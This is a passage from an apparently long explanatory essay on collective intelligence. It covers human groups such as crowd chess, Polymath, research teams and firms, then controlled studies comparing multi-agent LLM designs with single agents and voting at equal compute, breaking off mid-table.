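Conversational swarms are a more practical attempt to connect many minds. Rosenberg's *Collective Superintelligence* starts from the problem that conversation works best with about four to seven people. His firm, Unanimous AI, sells software that splits a large group into small ones that talk at the same time. A language model in each small group summarises the main points and passes them to its copies in the other groups, which bring them up in conversation. A good argument can therefore spread through hundreds of people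 without anyone following hundreds of speakers.

In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a Pilot Study* (Rosenberg and Willcox, 2023), 241 people estimated the number of gumballs in a jar from a photo. The average individual was off by 55%, the average of their separate guesses by 25%, and the swarm by 12%, though the study used only one jar. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024), groups of 35 took an IQ test of visual patterns. They scored 128 on average, compared with 100 for the average individual and 115 when the researchers combined separate answers. No individual in the comparison survey scored as high as the average swarm. However, one would expect the best of 35 people drawn at random from the general population to score slightly above 130.

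Most of this evidence comes from people at Unanimous AI, some of it with university co-authors. Independent research supports part of the idea. In 2018, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues reported an experiment in which 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires answered general-knowledge questions alone and then discussed some of them in groups of five. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. That experiment had no AI messengers, so small discussions followed by simple averaging might achieve much of what the swarms do. A fair test of the software would compare it with this simpler method.

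Rosenberg defines collective superintelligence as a group that solves problems better than any of its members. This is a much lower standard than Bostrom's, but the swarms don't always meet it. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations* (2024), Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues had groups of 25 to 30 people pick players for a fantasy football contest over 11 weeks. The swarm did better than 66% of the people who picked players on their own, so about a third of them did at least as well as the swarm.

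## Firms, research teams and mass collaborations

Most of the groups in these experiments met once, for an hour or two. Organisations can last for decades, and they do things no person could do alone, such as designing a modern airliner. AI Impacts gives the example of a hospital, which can treat more kinds of illness than any one of its doctors.

It is hard to say how much of what a large firm achieves comes from coordination. If 5,000 engineers spend eight years on an airliner, they put in 40,000 years of work, or about a thousand careers. They also have wind tunnels, computers and decades of earlier designs to work from, and the company picked them from a larger pool of applicants. An engineer working alone has none of these advantages. Badly organised companies have often closed, so the survivors make organisations look better than they typically are.

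Games remove some of these differences, because everyone faces the same position. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that companies far outperform individuals at work that many people can share, such as aircraft design, but that in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft would not have played the board game Go much better than its strongest player. It also cites Garry Kasparov's 1999 chess win against an online crowd.

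### Kasparov against the World

Microsoft hosted that game and let anyone with an internet connection join the World Team. Kasparov, the world champion, moved every other day. The team then had less than a day to vote, and it played the move with the most votes. Microsoft (1999) reported more than 58,000 voters from over 75 countries, but Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, put the usual number in any one vote at about 5,000.

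Four young players, aged 14 to 19, served as coaches and each recommended a move. According to Marko and Haworth, 90 to 95% of voters saw only these recommendations. The rest, perhaps 250 to 500 people, also followed an online bulletin board, where 10 to 20 regular analysts emerged. Marko was one of the board's volunteers, so he knew this group well but was not a neutral observer.

Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, connected the message board with the voters. She proposed a tenth move that nobody had played before in that position. Krush and Regan (1999) report in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* that she found it on an old pocket chess set, checked it with her trainers, then posted it on the message board and e-mailed another coach about it. The move won the vote narrowly, and Kasparov later called it an important contribution to chess. From then until the 50th move, the team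 always played what Krush recommended, even when the other three coaches disagreed.

Krush also kept a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves and replies with the best arguments for and against each. According to the physicist Nielsen in *Kasparov versus the World*, this stopped people from wasting time on moves that others had already refuted. Stronger players began to send her their ideas. One of them, Alexander Khalifman, won a world championship while the game was going on. Before the 16th move, he e-mailed Krush to correct her assessment of one option. She then looked harder at a different move, which the team played. People voting separately could not have produced that correction.

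The weak players did surprisingly little harm. Moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes got up to 10% of the votes, and in one round 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves. A reader of Nielsen's essay points out that a typical position has about 30 possible moves. If half of 5,000 voters choose at random, each move gets only about 83 random votes, so the voters who follow the coaches still decide the result. The random votes matter only when the leading moves are close, as on the 26th move, when Krush's recommendation won by 0.47 percentage points, or about two dozen votes in 5,000.

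Later computer analysis showed that the position after 50 moves was a draw with correct play. The team made the losing mistake on move 54, when it chose the pawn advance favoured by Krush and most of the board over a queen move that would have held the draw, which another coach, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended. The voting also had problems by then. One member showed that he could cast 5% of the votes by himself, for a move that gave away the queen. On move 58, Krush's recommendation reached the site late because of an e-mail failure, and a weaker move won the vote, though the game was already lost. The team resigned on October 22, four months after the start.

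Nielsen considers the game convincing evidence that large groups can solve creative problems well beyond any member's ability. Another of his readers, a strong amateur, disagrees and gives most of the credit to Krush and Khalifman. He argues that slow play removes much of a champion's advantage, since everyone can consult books and move the pieces around before choosing a move. He puts Khalifman about 150 rating points below Kasparov, which gives Khalifman an expected score of about 30% against him in an ordinary game. He would also have bet on three somewhat weaker grandmasters against Kasparov if they could analyse together.

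The second view seems closer to the truth, although both agree that working together helped. In 1996, another former champion, Anatoly Karpov, easily beat an online crowd that had no comparable system of coaches and shared analysis. The main change in 1999 was better coordination. Nobody tested how well Krush, her trainers and Khalifman would have played without the public, so it's unclear how much the other thousands added. Kasparov also had help from human advisers and a chess program, and he read the World Team's discussions.

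A larger crowd drew with Carlsen in 2025, but the result doesn't settle the question. TarjeiJS reports that the pieces started in shuffled positions, which made prepared openings much less useful to either side. Carlsen had also drawn with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11, so a crowd can draw with a player much weaker than a world champion.

### The first Polymath project

Ten years after Kasparov's game, mathematicians tried a similar collaboration on a research problem. In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large number of people could do mathematics together. He chose a problem about a version of noughts and crosses with three cells along each side and many dimensions. If somebody marks a fixed share of the cells, say 1%, a complete line must appear once the board has enough dimensions. Mathematicians had known this since 1991, but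 the proof used sophisticated tools from other branches of mathematics, and Gowers wanted an elementary one.

Gowers began on February 1. The first comment arrived seven hours later, according to Prospect's *Go figure*, and a high-school teacher and the mathematician Terence Tao were among the first to join. He announced a solution within six weeks. The Mathematical Association of America (2009) reports that more than two dozen people had written 800 substantive comments totaling 170,000 words.

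The number of people who did the work depends on what one counts. Nielsen, who set up the project's wiki, counted 23 people who made notable contributions. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* reported that six people, all professional mathematicians, did most of the work. Cranshaw and Kittur (2011), in *The polymath project*, found that a small share of the participants wrote most of the content, but that almost everyone contributed something influential. These findings are compatible, since a few people can develop most of an argument while others occasionally supply an example or notice a mistake.

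Harder problems seem to concentrate the work among even fewer people. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared the Polymath research projects with "mini-polymaths", in which many of the same people worked on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The mini-polymaths solved all their problems. The research projects had mixed success, and a smaller group dominated their discussions. Progress was also hard to recognise. Graduate students in applied mathematics, asked to pick out the comments that participants had marked as highlights, did only about as well as a computer program that used features such as wording.

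Nielsen suggests the project stayed small partly because it finished so quickly; open-source software communities usually take longer to grow. He also doubts that it could have grown much further in the same form, because following a conversation takes more effort as more people join. Reading the discussion's 170,000 words at an ordinary pace takes about 12 hours, and following the mathematics takes far longer.

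Gowers remarked that this sort of problem isn't supposed to be solved so quickly. Six good mathematicians in a room might have been just as fast, but nobody tested this. The project is good evidence that a strong group can work quickly in public, but much weaker evidence that the group needed public participation to be that fast.

A later Polymath project shows more clearly that such a group can be very good at extending new methods, though the largest changes of method came from individuals. In 2013, Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath group improved his method and within months reduced the gap to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, then reduced it to 600 with a new approach, which Tao had found independently. A second round of Polymath used that approach to reach 246.

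### Larger teams and their papers

The history of science offers many more cases, though less controlled ones. In 2007, Stefan Wuchty, Benjamin Jones and Brian Uzzi published an analysis of 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average science or engineering paper had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Teams received 1.7 times as many citations as single authors at the start of that period and 2.1 times as many at the end. Excluding self-citations did not eliminate this advantage.

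A team also uses more labour. If four people share a paper that gets 2.1 times as many citations as a solo paper, four solo papers would have collected more in total. Teams have a larger advantage among the most cited papers. In science and engineering, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to get at least 1,000 citations, whereas four independent solo papers would together have at most about four times a single paper's chance of producing one that did. This could mean that teams reach results their members would not have reached separately. But the figures don't show how much time anyone spent on a paper, and well-funded laboratories may both employ larger teams and attract more citations.

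Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones later dealt with part of this problem by comparing the same people working alone and in teams. Teams still received substantially more citations, but their success depended more on their less-cited members than on their most-cited one. A team's result was typically close to the harmonic mean of its members' individual citation scores. For two people with scores of 10 and 40, the harmonic mean is 16, well below the ordinary average of 25.

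Citations also don't distinguish a new direction from a useful addition to an old one. In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tried to separate the two with a disruption index, which looks at what later papers cite:

D = (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*).

Here *i* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only its references. D is close to 1 when later papers cite the paper instead of its references, and close to −1 when they cite it along with them. If 60 later papers cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, then D = 0.4.

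Across more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects, disruption fell as teams grew. For papers, it fell by about 70 percentiles as teams went from one author to fifty. Large teams built more on recent and popular work, while small teams drew more on older work. The same people tended to score lower when they worked in larger teams, so differences in who joins large teams don't fully explain the pattern.

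Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli have since questioned the index, arguing that it falls automatically as reference lists get longer. In the example above, if 400 more papers cited the older references, D would drop from 0.4 to 0.08 without any change in the new work. In their analysis, the negative link between team size and disruption was very small, and it turned positive for teams of eight or more. The claim that small teams disrupt and large teams develop is still plausible and fits the history of the prime gaps, but its statistical support is weaker than it first seemed.

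### Falling output per researcher

Technological progress has not sped up in proportion to the number of researchers. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided the growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by the 2010s this took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth per researcher had fallen by a factor of 41.

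The growth rate of chip performance stayed about the same even with 18 times as many researchers, possibly because the extra researchers mostly got in each other's way. The parallel-work exponent λ helps show how much this could explain. If chips had not become harder to improve, the larger workforce would have produced 18^λ times as much progress in a year.

| λ | Fall in output per researcher from crowding | Fall that remains to be explained |
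|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 18-fold |
| 0.7 | 2.4-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.2-fold | 4.2-fold |
| 0 | 18-fold | None |

Crowding could explain the whole fall in research productivity only if the extra researchers had added nothing. Much of the fall more likely happened because people made the easier improvements first. It also depends on how progress is measured. Going from two billion transistors to four billion adds a million times as many as going from 2,000 to 4,000, but both count as one doubling. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity rose enormously.

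Accumulated knowledge can also make teams larger. Benjamin Jones has argued that as a field grows, newcomers take longer to reach its frontier and each master a narrower part of it, so they have to work with people who have other skills. On this account, teams have grown partly because problems have become harder. Modern research may therefore require larger teams even if they are no more productive per person than the smaller teams of the past.

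### Estimates of λ for human research

Records of long-run growth can't measure λ by themselves. Suppose the growth rate of technology is proportional to

*n*^λ / *A*^β,

where *n* is the number of researchers, *A* is the level of technology and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. For technology to grow at a steady rate, λ times the growth rate of *n* must equal β times the growth rate of *A*. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year and technology by 1%, then β must be four times λ. A world with λ = 1 and β = 4 would fit these figures exactly as well as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 2.

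Economists have looked at how many patents firms get for their research spending. In 1993, Samuel Kortum reported that existing estimates of the exponent relating patents to spending ranged from 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.1, a hundredfold increase in spending would produce only 1.6 times as many patents, and at 0.6, 16 times as many. Growth models often use a value of about 0.5.

These are rough substitutes for λ. Money buys equipment as well as researchers, and patents differ greatly in value. Firms may spend more when they already have promising ideas, which would make spending look more productive than it is. Figures for separate firms also leave out some of the duplication between rivals, which λ for a whole field should include.

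Laboratories show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Isabelle Cook, Sam Grange and Adam Eyre-Walker studied the groups of 398 lead researchers in the life sciences in Britain. Larger groups published more papers, but groups twice the size published less than twice as many. Together, this evidence makes a λ below 1 likely for human research. It doesn't show whether λ in a given field is closer to 0.3 or 0.8. A thousand researchers would produce about 8 times the output of one if λ were 0.3, and about 250 times if it were 0.8.

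### A trial of management

Better organisation can raise output without adding people. The clearest evidence comes from a randomised trial that Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert and three colleagues published in 2013. They worked with 17 textile firms near Mumbai, which had an average of about 270 employees. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in every plant. In the randomly chosen treatment plants, they then spent four more months helping managers introduce up to 38 practices, such as recording the causes of defects, maintaining looms on a schedule and tracking yarn stocks.

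Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the other plants. Defects fell by more than 40%, and within three years the treated firms had opened more plants. Many owners had not adopted the practices earlier because they had never heard of them or doubted they would be profitable.

Because the extra help was assigned at random, differences in capital or staff are unlikely to explain the result. But the trial was small, with 20 plants in the main comparison. The consultants also brought outside knowledge, so part of the gain came from what managers learned rather than from how people worked together. About nine years after the trial, the original treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because managers had left or directors lacked time. They were still better managed than the comparison plants.

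A gain of 17% is large for five months of advice. A firm whose output grew with the square root of its workforce would need 37% more people to get the same increase. But the plants made the same kinds of cloth as before, with less waste, so the trial is evidence that organisation improves throughput and accuracy. It didn't test whether better management lets a group solve problems it couldn't solve before.

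### Why firms stop growing

In 1937, Ronald Coase explained why a single firm doesn't run the whole economy, even though coordination inside firms is useful. He argued that a firm grows until organising one more activity itself costs as much as leaving that activity to the market. A carmaker that buys tyres has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and enforce contracts. It can avoid these costs by making its own tyres, but then its managers have another factory to run. Managing tends to get more expensive as a firm expands, partly because managers make more mistakes when they have more to oversee.

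In 1967, Oliver Williamson described one reason, which he called loss of control. Instructions change a little each time they pass down a level, and people pursue their own aims. These losses compound, so if each level loses a tenth of the useful effort, a firm that adds five levels needs 69% more labour for each unit of output. A large firm can afford this only if its size brings savings elsewhere, such as cheaper supplies.

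This does not set a fixed limit. Walmart employs about 2.1 million people, but most of them work in stores that can run largely independently. Splitting a company into divisions similarly reduces how many decisions must reach the top. Such firms grow mainly by repeating work they already know how to do, which is much easier to divide than a research problem.

Information also changes on its way up, because employees have reasons to make it sound better. In 1962, William Read compared the problems that managers in three large American companies reported to their superiors with the problems they actually had. The managers who most wanted promotion tended to report least accurately, especially if they didn't trust their superior. Adding more people at the bottom doesn't help a company if what they know never reaches its directors.

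Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger disaster, found that NASA's engineers and managers disagreed widely about the risk of losing a space shuttle and its crew on any given flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers' estimates were as low as 1 in 100,000. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

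## Small groups of AI agents tested at equal cost

Researchers can test AI agents in a way they can't test a human organisation such as NASA. They can copy one model several times, change only who sends messages to whom, and give every arrangement the same computing budget. When all the agents have the same information, a group that talks usually does no better than a single agent or a vote with the same budget. Groups do much better when the information or the reading is split into separate pieces.

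### Votes, debates, coordinators and peer networks

In the simplest design, several agents answer a question separately and a program picks the most common answer. In a debate, agents first answer separately, then read each other's answers and revise their own, usually for two or three rounds. In a coordinator design, one agent splits the task, hands the parts to other agents, checks their results and writes the final answer. In a peer network, every agent can write to every other agent and no agent is in charge, so a debate is one kind of peer network.

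Talking is expensive because the sender has to write each message and every recipient has to read it. Suppose a question and an answer are 500 tokens each, so one attempt costs 1,000 tokens. The first round of a debate among five agents costs 5,000. In each later round, every agent reads the question and four answers and writes a new one, which comes to 3,000 tokens per agent. A debate of three rounds therefore costs 35,000 tokens, as much as 35 separate attempts. In general, a debate among *K* agents over *T* rounds costs as much as

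*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate attempts, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one attempt (one half in this example).

Many early reports of large gains from debate compared it with one attempt by one agent, so the gains included whatever the extra computation would have achieved without discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine published studies to separate the effect of discussion from that of extra computation. In one of them, by Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues, single attempts were right 67.0% of the time on average, and debates among five agents were right 71.5% of the time. But a vote on the answers the five agents gave before debating was right 74.7% of the time.

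Across the studies that compared groups with both a single attempt and several independent attempts, groups beat the single attempt in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared against several attempts. Most of the 53 had been small enough to be chance. These results show how much a lead can depend on the baseline, but not how often groups fail in general, because the nine studies are not a fair sample of the field: six of them were sceptical audits.

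### Gains on finance, losses on crafting

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest controlled test. Its current version covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using six benchmarks, while earlier versions covered 180 combinations using four. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. The table shows a single agent's success rate on five of the benchmarks, and the percentage by which each design raised or lowered that rate.

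| Task | Single agent | With a coordinator | Peer network | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +75% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 0% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −1% | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3% | −5% | −15% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50% | −42% | −70% |

The logs help explain the two extremes. To analyse a merger, a single agent searched the news and then company filings, without much depth. The coordinator had one agent look into regulation and news, another into filings and a third into the effect on operations, and then combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three steps. The coordinator had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory. Looking up the recipe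 took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

The losses on software are much less certain, because Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems per combination, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points on each result. The best group design, a hybrid that combines a coordinator with some contact between peers, succeeded 51.1% of the time. It fell short of the single agent by fewer than two successes in the 160 runs that eight models made on those problems.

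Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tend to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less to gain and the coordination overhead is the same. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only six benchmarks. When the analysis accounts for the correlation between results from the same benchmark, the term for this effect is no longer statistically significant. There are also exceptions. A peer network helped a little with office tasks, even though single agents already succeeded 63% of the time. Adding a coordinator lowered the success rate on command-line tasks by 19%, even though single agents succeeded only 34% of the time.

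### How errors spread

The same study estimates from the agents' logs how much each design amplifies errors, taking a single agent as 1. Independent agents score 17.2, peer networks 7.8, the hybrid 5.1 and groups with a coordinator 4.4. These figures estimate how much extra work results from failures between agents, not how many answers are wrong. That is an odd measure for independent agents, which never communicate. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a ratio of about 1.2.

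The rate at which agents left out something they had already established was 24.1% for independent agents, about the same as for the worst single agents. It was 11.2% in peer networks and 8.3% with a coordinator, presumably because another agent read the work before it became the answer. Misread messages and conflicts over who does what had a rate of 12.4% in the hybrid, compared with 1.8% under a coordinator alone.

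In the independent design, a program joined the agents' answers end to end without comparing them or counting votes, so the poor results are not evidence against voting. None of the five designs had agents work alone and then vote, so even the finance gains have not been tested against that method.

It is also unclear how closely the groups and single agents were matched on computation. Kim and colleagues write in one place that they matched the total number of iterations (rounds of thinking and acting) and in another that they matched reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per trial. Groups with a coordinator succeeded about as often overall as single agents but had less than a third as many successes per thousand tokens. That seems inconsistent with equal token use, unless the matching excluded the tokens that agents spent on messages. Some of the 81% gain may therefore come from extra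 computation, though the same extra computation did not help on the other benchmarks.

### The data-processing inequality

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect little from groups. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, including its own notes, and M the messages that a group passes on in place of C. If the messages depend only on C, then

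I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality.

Suppose a detective has four equally likely suspects, so identifying the culprit takes two bits of information, and the case file contains both. A colleague's summary clears two suspects but doesn't distinguish between the other two, so it contains only one bit, and someone who reads only the summary can't recover the other. Someone with the whole file could always write the same summary and reason from it as its reader would, so the best possible use of the file is at least as good as the best possible use of the summary. The same reasoning applies to the hierarchies discussed earlier.

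The argument assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of its context. Real models overlook facts in long texts, and a good summary can help. It also assumes that the group gets no information the single agent lacks, which is false when agents hold different documents or run different searches. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar result and adds that the result applies to ideal reasoners. A real model can often get more out of the same text by thinking longer, and a discussion is one way to do that.

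Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require several facts in a row, such as when the university that trained a bridge's architect opened. They capped thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning, not counting the prompt or the final answer. The table gives average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions. In the chain, a planner divides the question into steps, and each agent passes its result to the next. In the last column, a judge picks one of several independent answers.

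| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Chain of agents | Debate | Judge picks an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Groups outperform a single agent only at 100 tokens, which is too few for any of the designs to reason properly. With larger budgets, most groups nearly match the single agent. The budget is only an upper limit, though, and the groups often use far more of it. On the harder questions, one of the models, Qwen3-30B, working alone used an average of 1,462 of its 10,000 tokens and answered 27.1% correctly. The design with a judge used 6,230 and answered 24.5% correctly.

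Debate's one clear success was with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder questions, where it beat the ordinary single agent by 3 to 10 percentage points at every budget. The computation may not have been equal, because Google treats Gemini's thinking budget as a guide rather than a strict limit, and groups produced more visible reasoning than single agents under the same setting. Asking the single agent to consider several readings of the question first narrowed the gap.

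The chain of agents did worse than the single agent overall, but it correctly answered some questions that the single agent got wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 1,175 of the harder questions both ways with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Both methods were right on 265 questions, only the single agent on 124, and only the chain on 72. The chain considered about twice as many people, places and other names, which sometimes led it to the right answer but more often to a wrong one. Choosing the right answer whenever either method found it would have given an accuracy of 39%, compared with 33% for the single agent.

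To test the assumption about context, Tran and Kiela damaged the model's reasoning text before it gave its answer. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the chain was clearly better at 70%. The single agent also stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, and kept a slight edge even when they deleted most of the text. A chain of agents may therefore help when misleading material has corrupted the reasoning, though few real documents are as garbled as the text in the 70% test.

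### Why the two studies differ

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi attributes the disagreement to the tasks and to what each study held equal. Kim and colleagues gave agents tools and matched the number of iterations, which can vary in length. Tran and Kiela gave agents questions without tools and matched the number of thinking tokens. Neither measure fully counts the computation agents use to read each other's messages. The 45% threshold also does not hold in Tran and Kiela's results, where groups do slightly worse than a single agent whether that agent scores above or below it.

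This comparison uses only Kim and colleagues' results on software and command-line tasks, so it explains the losses better than the gains. The finance gains probably came from agents searching separately and bringing back facts that none of them had at the start. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't limit the group to what one agent already knew. A single agent could have run the same searches, but it would have needed to think of them all and keep track of the results.

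### Redundancy among copies

Copies of one model learned from the same text, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and discussion can make this worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate 250 exam questions for three rounds. After the debate, all five copies gave the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% when five copies answered separately. The debate's final answers were right 56.7% of the time, while a vote of 16 separate attempts was right 58.1% of the time and used less than three quarters of the tokens. A difference in accuracy that small could be chance, but the experiment makes a large benefit from debate unlikely for this model.

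In another version, each message an agent received was about a different question from the one it was answering. These debates still reached 55.0%, so the content of the messages can have added very little.

A simple model shows why discussion might help weak agents and harm strong ones. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a* and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Accuracy then moves towards

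*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, discussion stops helping once agents are 67% accurate. Agents that start at 50% rise to 55% after one round, while those that start at 80% fall to 76%. The model leaves out how many of the other agents are right, which surely matters in practice. It suggests letting agents change an answer only when an outside check, such as running the code, supports the change. That lowers *b* and so raises the accuracy at which discussion stops helping. A fair test would give the single agent the same check.

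Mixing different models should make their errors less alike, and the earlier finding that two diverse agents can match sixteen similar ones supports doing so. Other results are weaker. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined Llama with a Qwen model of similar size, the correlation between the agents' errors fell by 0.175, but the accuracy of their vote rose by only 0.3 percentage points. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed groups on web research. Those with a coordinator did 12.6 points worse on average than groups made up only of the stronger model, and mixed peer networks did 2 points better, mostly because of their stronger member. Diversity therefore seems to help when the added model is about as good as the others and fails on different problems. Replacing a strong agent with a weaker one can easily reduce performance by more than the added diversity improves it.

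### Groups that beat any-of-n

A paper by He and colleagues uses three of the yardsticks described earlier to define levels of group performance. A group reaches level 1 by beating a single agent, level 2 by beating the vote at equal cost, and level 3 by beating any-of-n at equal cost. When all agents had the same information, three published methods, including debate, failed to reach level 2 on any of six benchmarks. On a set of very hard science questions, four copies of a stronger model did not even reliably beat a single copy.

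The results change when each agent holds different facts. He et al. tested four copies of the model Qwen3.8-27B on 65 hidden profiles. The table compares the group's accuracy with the any-of-n score for the same number of tokens.

| What the agents exchange | Group's accuracy | Any-of-n at equal cost | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages on a shared board | 36.9% | 70.0% | 2 |
| Answers and reasons, in a debate of two rounds | 68.8% | 70.3% | 2 |
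| The same for three rounds, after a hint that the facts are split | 84.1% | 73.2% | 3 |
| All facts attached to a shared record, with comments | 88.1% | 69.1% | 3 |
| Only the facts that each agent alone holds | 95.9% | 64.9% | 3 |

The last method also cost the least of those in the table, about as much as six independent agents, compared with eleven for the longer debate. Debates do worse because agents share conclusions drawn from only some of the facts, and other agents adopt them instead of asking for the facts they lack. Even an agent with all the facts could be misled by another agent's comments on them.

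Splitting the facts among agents makes level 3 possible because each agent working independently has so little information. If each has a 2% chance of solving a problem alone, six independent attempts have only an 11% chance of producing at least one right answer. If each has an 80% chance, six attempts almost always include a right answer, so discussion can add practically nothing.

An extreme case is a puzzle in which each of three agents sees one coin and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. Seeing one or even two of the coins gives no information about the answer. If the agents guess separately, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one is right, but none of them knows which. If they tell each other what they see, all three know the answer.

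The groups in the table gained mostly by pooling information, since an agent with all the facts and the same budget was right 94.2% of the time, almost as often as the best method. In practice pooling can be very useful, because no single agent or person has access to all the information in a large organisation.

Agents don't reliably share their information unless someone arranges it. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's version of the test, with five copies of the small Llama model, all the agents disclosed all their private facts in only 6% of cases. The debates picked the right one of four options 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A single copy given all the facts was right 92.5% of the time. When an agent and the other four all favoured the wrong option, that agent abandoned it only 4.4% of the time.

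Besides sharing facts, agents can benefit from dividing up the reading. In another of He and colleagues' tests, the answer was spread over more documents than any one agent could read in full. Agents that organised themselves kept opening the same documents and scored 20.0%. When three agents each read a separate part of the collection and a fourth combined their findings, the group scored 93.0%. Independent agents run at equal cost scored about 17%, even when a question counted as solved if any one of them solved it (any-of-n).

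### Agents that organise themselves

He and colleagues also let agents organize themselves. In the split-fact decisions, each of four agents could read only one message but could give that right to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough of these rights to read everything, and the others relied on its answer. Allowing transfers raised accuracy from 49.6% to 67.7%, but the agents used about two thirds of their tokens on negotiating and waiting, and the group cost as much as 21 independent agents. When the researchers assigned one agent to read everything, accuracy was 86.3% at about half the cost. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3.8-27B often gave one agent the right to read everything.

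Training can make groups better at sharing information. He and colleagues had four copies of a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, debate new decisions with the facts split among them, then trained the model on the messages that passed automatic checks and repeated the process. Over five generations, the group's accuracy rose from 50.9% to 88.6%, and its cost fell from that of about 14 independent agents to that of about 8. They measured this on the same 200 decisions they had used to choose between versions, so the 88.6% is probably somewhat too high. An agent working alone with its share of the facts was still right less than 18% of the time, although some of its answers were marked wrong only because a program couldn't read them.

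On another benchmark, which involved planning how to stack blocks, the group improved from 61.3% to 95.0% over four generations. On this benchmark the members improved too, and the share of a single agent's final plans that were valid rose from 42.3% to 77.3%. By the end, the group found a valid plan exactly as often as at least one of its four members did.

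## How AI teams scale on long tasks

Most of the tests so far gave agents short problems. On a task that lasts hours, an agent can try an idea, measure the result and tell the others while they are still working. On such tasks, teams of up to about ten agents sometimes do better than far more agents working separately, as long as they get feedback on their progress. Adding agents beyond that has helped much less.

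### Two agents or twice the time

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested copies of Qwen3.8-27B on 12 tasks, such as filling the gaps in a formal proof or speeding up a calculation on a graphics chip. Agents usually had 12 hours, and on most tasks an automatic scorer rated their attempts as they worked. Agents in a team had separate workspaces and a shared forum, but no manager or roles. A team's score was the best score any member achieved.

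One task was to write a program that sorts the items in a network into categories. Agents working alone averaged 52.0 out of 100 after six hours and only 52.7 after 12. Teams of two averaged 57.4 after six hours, which is also 12 agent-hours in total. But the better of two agents working separately for six hours averaged 57.6, so the teams' gain came from having a second attempt rather than from talking.

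This comparison covers one task and only ten teams. The six-hour scores come from runs scheduled for 12 hours, and an agent that knew it had six might have paced itself differently.

### What sharing adds

Sharing made a clear difference when ten agents worked on the same task. Teams of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. Both setups used ten agents for 12 hours, so extra attempts can't explain the gap. The teams were ahead in 8 of the 12 tasks. The table shows five of these tasks. Each has its own scale, and higher is better.

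| Task | Best of 10 separate agents | One team of 10 | Best of 100 separate agents | Best of 10 teams of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting items in a network | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Filling gaps in a formal proof | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
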